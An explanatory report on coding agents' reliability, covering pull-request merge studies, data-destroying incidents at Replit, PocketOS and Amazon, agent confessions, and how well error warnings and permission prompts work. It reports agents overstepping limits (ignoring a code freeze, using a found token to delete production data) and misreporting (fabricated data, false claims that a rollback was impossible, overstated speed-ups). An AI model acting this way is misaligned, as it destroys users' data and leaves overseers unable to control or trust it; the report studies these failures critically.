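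OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These rates are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from differences in how task length is measured, since an expert may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. The rest probably exists because real work is messier. The OpenAI and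 Google figures are more relevant to a team deciding what it can safely hand over to agents, although they describe research work at AI companies, not ordinary software projects.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

The AIDev dataset is a much larger record of agents' work. Its fourth version contains 2.7 million pull requests that coding agents have opened in public GitHub projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used the dataset to study Python projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. They counted the pull requests that each agent had opened by 20 November 2025 and that the projects had since merged or rejected.

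| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Overall, the projects merged 77% of the pull requests, but Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Without Codex, the share falls to 55%. The table is also a poor ranking of the agents, because they worked in different projects on different tasks. In addition, users of the server version of Codex see the result before deciding whether to open a pull request, so many bad attempts may never reach GitHub. Devin's 38% is well below the 67% that Cognition reported for its customers in the same month, which shows how much a merge rate depends on whose pull requests are counted.

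Agents do best at narrow, well-defined tasks. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) summarises a study by Ehsani and colleagues of about 33,000 agent pull requests. Projects merged changes to documentation, continuous integration and build settings more often than bug fixes and performance improvements. Failed pull requests tended to touch more files and to fail automatic checks more often.

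Projects still merge people's pull requests more often than agents', on average. Njoku and colleagues compared 33,596 agent pull requests with about 6,600 from people and found that projects merged the agents' work faster but less often. This comparison is hard to interpret because people and agents may choose different tasks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests from the same authors in the same projects, and that those made with Claude Code still had a lower merge rate.

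Many of the accepted changes were not ready when the agent submitted them. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged most of the Claude Code pull requests, but a person had to revise nearly half of those merged first. The revisions mainly fixed bugs, improved documentation or brought the code into line with the project's own standards. Even more code is dropped before it reaches a pull request. Zhang and Sun report that Baumann and colleagues studied about 6,000 recorded sessions and found that only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions that users saved.

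The reasons for rejection are harder to establish, because reviewers often give none. When Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 closed agent pull requests by hand, they found no visible reason for a third of the rejections, and only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. Ehsani and colleagues found that the most common reasons were that reviewers had abandoned the pull request, another one already existed for the same change, or it had failed a build or a test. Other researchers looked only at rejected pull requests with review comments and found that the main problem was code that didn't work. These results are compatible, because reviewers who comment have usually read the code, and ignored pull requests have no comments to classify.

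### Merged code that fails and rejected code that works

Checking whether merged changes work requires running the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Merged, Not Measured* for performance fixes, which are meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. They identified 1,262 such fixes by six agents. Projects had merged 57% of the fixes they had closed, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

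The researchers then re-ran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement claimed in the pull request, three improved the program by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests did not cover. A fix for speed should not change the program's results, so these changes were possible new bugs that the projects accepted.

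They also tried to re-run 30 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement. Twenty-three ran, and the claim held for six. Those six projects had turned down a real improvement, though perhaps for good reasons, such as code that would be hard to maintain. Qi and colleagues may have missed some real gains because they ran each fix only three times, mostly on test data that an agent had made.

The project's history with agents was the best predictor of a merge. Acceptance rose from 31–37% where the agent had little or no good record in the project to 70% where its record was strong. Acceptance was also higher in projects that had previously merged a larger share of other agent pull requests, rising from 33% to 84%. Tests made no difference to acceptance. Trust based on past work is reasonable, and some projects may suit agents better, but reviewers can't judge from a good record whether the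 next fix is correct.

In one quick merge from the study, Devin submitted a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it cut a slow function's running time from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer tightened the time limit in the test Devin had added, another approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived. Nobody reported measuring the speed-up again, but the test gave some protection because it would fail if the function took more than a second.

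Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests receive no human review, as Qi and colleagues note. When one of these is merged, the merge is not evidence that a person checked the code.

Merged agent code is not necessarily worse than merged human code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked how often merged pull requests introduced bugs, using 2,275 from agents and 2,275 from people. The agents' rates were similar or lower, and most differences were not statistically significant. However, the agents had mainly done repetitive, well-structured work, and the comparison excludes pull requests that the projects rejected.

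### Six ways the work goes wrong

The first kind of failure is misreading the user's intent. The agent writes working code for something the user did not ask for, or overlooks a condition the user took for granted. In one ShellBench task, agents did not account for someone having to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. Software projects have many such unstated conditions. Farrag describes an agent that featured one version of a function in documentation it wrote for Phoenix, an open-source tool. A reviewer pointed out that users more often needed another version, which already existed in a file the agent had not changed.

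Agents also change more than the task requires. Of the agents' performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, 46% revised several related files, compared with 27% in an earlier collection of fixes by people. The two collections come from different projects, so the difference may not be entirely due to the agents. Each additional file still means more for the reviewer to understand and more places where the program's behaviour might change.

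Plausible but wrong code is harder to spot because it runs and looks sensible. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports on eight projects in which scientists used agents to update old research programs. The agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. One team had agents rewrite STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic code belong in a genome. The team ran the original and the rewrite on 10,000 pieces from yeast cells, and in one of two tests the two programs agreed on 99.815%. When there is no older program to compare with, a wrong formula could produce believable numbers for years.

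Code can do everything the user asked for and still have security flaws. Suppose the hotel's agent adds a search box that copies whatever a guest types into a database command. The search box finds every ordinary name, so it passes the tests. But an attacker could type part of a command instead of a name and read other guests' details. In ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement. In 18.6% of attempts at a task about handing over a laptop, agents failed to recognise and hide a secret token used for bank uploads.

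Bloated code works but is longer than necessary. According to Farrag, Huang and colleagues found that agents working on crewAI, a Python project, often ignored existing code they could have reused. The next person to fix a bug may then have to find and repair several copies of the same logic. In a related finding, Qi and colleagues reported that deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones.

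Both agents and people sometimes miss code that already exists in a project. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% pointed to something that already existed elsewhere in the project. Such comments were more common in larger projects, but the pattern was similar for people's pull requests, and Farrag found no robust difference specific to agents.

In the sixth kind of failure, the agent reports having done more than it did. This can make any of the other five harder to find, because many users read the agent's report before the code, or instead of it.

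### Reports that claim too much

The re-run performance fixes show directly that agents' reports on their own work can be wrong. Although the claims were specific and came with the code, 12 of the 30 merged fixes did not deliver the improvement claimed in their pull requests. Among the rejected fixes that ran, 17 of 23 claims did not hold up. These samples are too small to give a general rate of false claims, and claims about speed are unusually easy to get wrong because timings vary from run to run.

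Agents often give little evidence for their claims. Only 11% of the 1,262 performance fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Peng and colleagues (cited by Qi and colleagues) found that 45.7% of agents' performance pull requests mentioned any kind of validation, compared with 63.6% of people's.

An agent can mislead the user with a false report without intending to. It may have run a test that was too weak, measured the wrong thing or lost track of an earlier failure when the program summarised a long conversation. TechRadar reports that the agents used by OpenAI's researchers need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

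## What happened when coding agents destroyed live data?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, three developers publicly described how a coding agent had destroyed data they were using. Unlike a false claim in a pull request, which can wait until a reviewer notices it, a deletion takes effect at once. Two of the developers recovered their data from copies they had thought were lost or had not known about. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own posts, and some of it comes only from the agents.

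### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. Replit also hosts the finished program and its database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about his progress. On 17 July he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, and the agent then deleted his database.

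Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The project's standing instructions, in replit.md, included the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In messages quoted by 80 Level, the agent wrote that it had run a database push anyway, a command that changes a database to match the structure described in the code. The agent was working in development but could also write to the production database, and nothing made it wait for approval. Fortune reported that, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

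According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent at first said only that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. It later confirmed that it had run the command and told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.

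Replit, which provided both the agent and the infrastructure, accepted fault. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to The Stack, Masad also said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. Lemkin blamed Replit for an agent that "ignores all orders", but he later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. The number of deleted records and the agent's messages come from Lemkin's posts, not from Masad's statement.

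### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not fit the system it was trying to use.

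Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. To get around the problem, it looked for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave full control over his account at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, or storage area. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, and the whole deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and the backups seemed to disappear with it.

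On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS got all its data back.

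Crane blamed both Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway, whose failures he considered "arguably worse" because they affected every customer. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. He also acknowledged that the agent had used an old part of Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it requests) that lacked a safeguard. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway has since added the delay to the API. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib reports no reply from either.

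Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full control. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Even a token restricted to the production environment might have allowed this deletion, because these restrictions limit where a token works rather than what it can do there.

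### The 48,000 files, September 2026

The third case comes from a since-deleted Reddit post by a developer whom the agent called Craig. He had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told it to copy the files it needed, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) explains that the existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

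The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script deleted the mirror's files folder by folder. It had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of pointer, so the script followed them and started deleting the live project, according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, 48,218 from the live project and 7,332 from the old mirror.

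Git, the program that records changes to a project, keeps its data in a hidden folder inside the project. The script deleted most of that data too, so the developer lost much of his project's history. A list of 7,221 file paths survived, but without the files' contents. The agent then wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

Unlike the agents at Replit and PocketOS, this one was trying to do what its user wanted. It worked on a mirror copy, as he had told it to, and its script included an incomplete safeguard. A more forceful instruction would probably not have helped. The setup lacked a barrier that would keep the script inside the mirror whatever the code did. Claude Code's built-in sandbox can provide one, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

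The developer admitted that he had no current copy of the project on another machine, and most Reddit commenters blamed him for that. The files were on his own computer, so no infrastructure provider or other outside company had a spare copy. Neither TechRadar nor Antipov reports any response from Anthropic. Nobody has reported that the developer recovered the files, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

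Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar bug. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear temporary files, and the agent tested whether the script would block the deletion of his home directory. The script correctly identified the directory as off limits, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the directory because it used a variable that still held its location. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

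### An outage at Amazon

Large companies have more safeguards than a lone developer, but those safeguards can also have gaps. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reported that a senior employee had told the Financial Times there had been two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

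Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also said that the same mistake could have happened with any tool or with manual work, and denied that the second outage had taken place. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default.

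These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because permissions determine what an agent can do and the agent chooses among those actions. Amazon may well be right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but its reply does not address the claim that Kiro chose to delete it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production, which suggests that this safeguard had been missing. The evidence about Kiro's decision comes from anonymous employees, while Amazon, which sells Kiro, is the source for the permissions.

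In March, Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, about outages of its shopping site. Amazon said AI had played a part in only one of the outages, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The tool needed no access in that case, because the engineer carried out the action.

### An instruction is not an enforced limit

Lemkin and Crane both had written rules forbidding what their agents did. A rule in a file such as replit.md is only part of the prompt. The model usually follows it, but nothing else in the system checks whether it has. An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, if the hotel's developer gives her agent a database account that can read bookings but not delete them, the database will refuse a deletion even if the model ignores her instruction to leave the live database alone.

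Lemkin found this out when he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July. He wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and the agent broke the new freeze seconds later. Crane similarly called the rules in an agent's prompt "advisory, not enforcing".

Instructions can also have gaps that a reader fills without noticing. The PocketOS agent later quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. The rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a Git command, but a person would probably have applied it anyway because the deletion was worse than anything the rule mentioned.

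Enforced limits can also fail if the program that enforces them has a bug. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced its plan mode.

### Excess access, no confirmation and exposed backups

The agents in these cases could all reach systems that their tasks did not require. Replit's agent could write to production while it worked in development, and Craig's agent could delete files anywhere in his project when it only needed to replace the mirror. At PocketOS, the agent got its extra access from a token that Crane had never meant it to use. An agent that can read a developer's files can also read any passwords and tokens in them, so it has access to whatever they unlock. According to Briefly's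 *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than intended.

None of the agents had to wait for a person's approval before destroying data. Replit's agent ran its command without asking Lemkin. Crane complains that Railway's API did not require anyone to confirm the deletion, but he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. The agents then worked too fast for anyone to intervene. Craig's agent deleted more than 500 files a second, so even if he had noticed after ten seconds, he would already have lost thousands.

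A permission prompt would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. A request to delete a volume during a routine staging task should make anyone suspicious. But Craig would have seen a request to run a script that deleted the old mirror, which was part of the job. To reject it, he would have had to read the code and notice that its check for symbolic links missed junctions.

Backups explain most of the difference in outcomes. Lemkin and Crane recovered their data because Replit and Railway had copies that the agents had not destroyed. Craig kept his Git history in the same folder as his files, and the script deleted both. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup. Users also need to know which backups they have. Crane did not know about Railway's off-site copies, so his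 customers spent a Saturday doing manual work.

### What is an agent's confession worth?

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane described this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty.

A model writes a confession from the prompt, like any other reply. By then the prompt contains the rules, the commands, their results and the user's angry question, which is enough for a convincing admission. A different model that had deleted nothing could write much the same confession from the same record, so the confession is weak evidence of why the first model ran the command. A person might explain such a mistake by saying they "panicked", but a model's use of the word is no evidence that anything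 like panic occurred in it.

The way a user asks also affects the answer. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. Lemkin also had it write an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke argues that such pressure makes further mistakes more likely, because a model's earlier messages influence its later ones. Answers also vary by chance. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time it gets the same prompt.

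The Replit agent's statements were unreliable even on matters simpler than its motives. Its first message about the empty database did not mention the command it had run, and it later falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. It also told Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work", although he had been using Replit for only about a week. Some of the data may have been older, but the agent's remorseful wording is not evidence for the figure.

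Parts of an agent's confession are still useful as leads. Logs can show whether and when a command ran, and anyone can open the rules file to see whether it contains the rule the agent quotes. What a model wrote before it acted is better evidence of its reasons than its later explanation, though it can also be incomplete. Craig's agent reported the damage without being pressed, and its script had kept a count of the deleted files, which is more informative than an apology.

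Users can also be wrong about the cause. In one case discussed on Hacker News, a developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly destroying unsaved changes to a project. The developer later found that the changes were lost because one of their own tools, which they had left running, kept resetting the folder.

### What these cases cannot show

Nobody outside the vendors knows how many sessions agents run, so outsiders can't calculate an accident rate from these cases. Ten disasters could mean one in 100,000 sessions or one in 100 million, depending on whether agents ran a million sessions or a billion, and the published record is consistent with both. It also doesn't show whether agents delete data more often than people do, because nobody has counted accidents by agents and by people in the same way.

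The number of disasters is unknown too. People who lose data and recover it quickly have little reason to post about it, and companies usually keep their investigations private. The Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. But dramatic stories spread widely. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and many of its readers probably missed the news that he got the data back.

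The cases don't show which products are safer either. Claude models were running at PocketOS and on Craig's and Guillemot's computers. But Claude would appear in many accident reports even if it were as safe as its competitors, because Claude Code was the most widely used agent at work in JetBrains' 2026 survey, and other agents such as Cursor can run Claude models.

Incident databases have the same limits, and their entries can go out of date. The OECD entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the previous months. Both describe the situation before Railway restored the database.

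## What do warnings about errors tell users, and do users act on them?

Vendors warn users in several ways that coding agents make mistakes. A warning is useful if it gives people information they lack and leads them to check more or check better. The most common warnings contain very little information, and in experiments they have had a modest effect on behaviour or none.

### Five kinds of warning

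A preview label suggests that users should expect more faults than in a finished product, but not how many or what kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, in which a classifier vets the agent's actions in place of the user, as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic dropped the label on 10 July. Users can't tell from the label's removal how many errors remain or what kind, and the classifier may make as many as it did before.

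A standing notice is a line of text that stays on the screen whatever the model produces, usually telling users that the model can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes these notices as "ubiquitous" on the major platforms.

A warning can go further by including an instruction to review all output. When launching Codex in May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "remains essential for users to manually review and validate all agent-generated code" before integrating or running it.

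A warning can also be part of an option's name. For example, users can turn off every permission prompt in Claude Code by starting it with "--dangerously-skip-permissions". Unlike a notice that is always displayed, the word "dangerously" appears only when someone chooses the risky setting.

Some vendors also publish measurements of their tools' limits, in engineering posts or in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of a set of dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, so the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

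### Reviewing everything while running many agents

In the same announcement, OpenAI told users to review all code and, drawing on early testers' experience, recommended giving well-defined tasks to several agents at once. It expected this to become the normal way to produce high-quality code. Codex typically took between one and 30 minutes per task.

Suppose the hotel's developer gives five agents one task each, and each agent finishes in 15 minutes. If she needs ten minutes to read and test each diff properly, every 15 minutes of agent work creates 50 minutes of reviewing. She can still follow OpenAI's instruction, but then the agents are idle most of the time, and a sixth agent wouldn't help. If she keeps all five busy, she has three minutes to review each diff.

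The two pieces of advice are compatible if developers start tasks only as fast as they can review the results. Running agents in parallel then lets them start one job before another finishes, and small, well-defined changes are the easiest to read. One early customer, the email company Superhuman, let product managers make small code changes with Codex, involving an engineer only for the code review. Engineers still check the code, but they now have to read changes from colleagues who did not write code before. The announcement promised speed but did not estimate how long the reviewing would take. Chen and Stratton found that pull requests took longer to merge after firms adopted agents, which suggests that the omission mattered.

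OpenAI trained Codex to cite terminal logs and files as evidence of its actions, so users can confirm that the tests ran and passed. The logs can reveal a false report, but not a test that checks the wrong thing. OpenAI also wrote that Codex tells users when it is uncertain or when tests fail. If these warnings are accurate, they are more useful than an instruction to review everything, because they point to particular changes. OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for how often faulty code came without a warning.

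### A notice on every change

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the hotel's software and 10 of them are faulty. If all 100 carry the notice "AI can make mistakes", each still has a 10% chance of being faulty, so the notice doesn't help the developer choose which ones to check.

Now suppose a tool flags 8 of the 10 faulty changes and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
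|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, with a constant notice | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Flagged changes | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Changes without a flag | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |

The flag is informative because it appears on 80% of the faulty changes and only 10% of the sound ones. The constant notice is equally likely to appear on both, so it doesn't change the odds that a given change is faulty. If the developer has time to review only 17 changes, she will read an average of 1.7 faulty ones if she picks at random, and eight if she reads the 17 that are flagged. She would still miss the two faulty changes that weren't flagged.

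A constant notice can still correct a user who assumed that the agent made no errors. It gives her a reason to check the agent's work, though it can't show her where to look. But few users may still think that agents make no errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used chatbots at least once a month, in which 81% had come across false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Only 8.9% had used a chatbot for coding, but developers who work with agents every day have probably seen errors too. The notice also doesn't help a user who expects one faulty change in 100 when the real figure is one in ten, because "can make mistakes" is true at both rates.

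### Do disclaimers change what people do?

All but 39 of the 1,000 people in that survey checked chatbot answers at least sometimes, but only 14 always did. Telling users to review everything therefore means asking them to do what very few people do with a chatbot, although developers may take more care with production code.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether a disclaimer changes behaviour by comparing people who saw one with people who didn't. They asked 400 people to answer hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered by themselves, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, like the disclaimers on chatbots such as ChatGPT.

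The reminder helped participants judge when to follow the advice on the logic questions. When the advice was wrong and contradicted their first answer, they switched to it 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often with the reminder (71%) than without it (66%), so the reminder did not simply make them distrust all the advice. It did not clearly improve their judgment in the jar task. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly in either task.

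The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could follow the advice in the reminder to verify. The reminder must have worked by making people think again, which takes a few seconds. Verifying an agent's change can take much longer, and the experiment does not show whether a reminder would persuade a busy developer to do it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a more discouraging result. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it a little less, but did not reliably make them less sure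 that they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. The researchers conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

The results could not rule out a small effect. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a factual mistake because people want to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices about factual mistakes have the same weakness, but did not test this. Code is closer to the logic questions because it has right and wrong answers, but a benefit on one of two tasks is weak evidence for relying on a notice.

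### When the model states its own doubts

An AI that expresses doubt about particular answers could direct people to the ones most likely to be wrong, which a standing notice cannot do. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of these people used an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. They got 72.8% of the questions right when half of the engine's answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", compared with 63.9% when none of its answers expressed doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", led to a smaller improvement that may have been due to chance. People without the AI got 74.2% right.

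The researchers had added the doubts at random, so they were no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. As in the hotel example, they gave users no more information than a constant notice would. They still helped, because these users trusted a poor system too much and any reason for caution improved their results. This is the best evidence in defence of constant notices. But with an agent that is right 90% of the time, random doubts would mostly make people check correct work.

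Warnings that match a model's actual errors should work better, but models have been poor at producing them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to represent their own uncertainty. This matters because people respond to a confident tone. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Both studies tested older models, so current ones may judge their own work better.

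More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In an experiment with 192 people and another set of medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. When people saw a score for each step of the AI's reasoning, they searched the internet less often and opened fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of outside evidence. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

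People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In a separate experiment, the researchers showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each. Some also saw a confidence indicator, which was set high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. Among them, a high rating instead of a low one raised the answer's perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, almost exactly as much as the answer being correct did.

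Only one of these experiments involved code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers corrected the output of an early code-writing model in three tasks. They took 9.3 minutes on average without highlights, and 9.6 minutes when the tool highlighted the parts the model had given a low probability. When it highlighted the parts that other programmers had tended to change, they took 8.6 minutes, significantly less than with the probability highlights. The differences in correctness could have been due to chance.

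Those better highlights depended on repairs that six people had already made to the same code, and no such repairs exist for a change an agent has just written. Even with those repairs, the highlights missed some errors. In one task, the tool highlighted a stray zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the supplied tests, but the program still failed in a case the tests did not cover.

Giving users something they can check may be more useful than a statement of doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. If the same is true of coding agents, a fluent explanation of a code change may make a reviewer trust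 it too much, while a link to the failed test or the relevant line of code would help.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Warnings can lose their effect as people get used to them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) summarises research in which a person has to notice a warning, understand it and then act on it, and repeated exposure makes them less likely to notice it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with AI disclaimers and suggests using different colours for different levels of risk. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the benefit of their reminder would last. Their participants answered only four questions, and those in the search-engine experiment answered eight, so both studies tested warnings that were still new to participants.

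Permission prompts provide better evidence, because a developer may see dozens in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since 97% of the requests may be harmless. But when Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, the testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts work badly.

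Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms of what the user wanted, and users presumably see plans less often. Some of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach, not decisions about safety.

Users who tire of a warning may also switch it off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic advises against skipping permissions outside isolated environments, but it does not report how many of these sessions ran in one. Some users may therefore have heeded the word "dangerously" in the option's name and taken precautions. Frequent prompts may have left the others less protected than a few well-chosen ones would have.

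### What a useful warning contains

A warning can help a user decide what to do if it gives an error rate, when errors are likely, what form they usually take, and an action the user can realistically carry out. An invented example for the hotel's developer might read: "In 500 repairs to date calculations, 30 contained an error that the project's tests missed, usually when one booking ended on the day another began. Try a same-day arrival before you merge." She could then weigh a 6% risk against the few minutes the test would take.

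Few real warnings contain all of this. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't include an error rate, the conditions in which errors occur, or a typical failure. OpenAI's instruction for Codex does include an action, reviewing the code, but not every user can do it. A programmer can review one short diff, but a vibe coder who can't program would need a different instruction, such as to try the program on invented data first.

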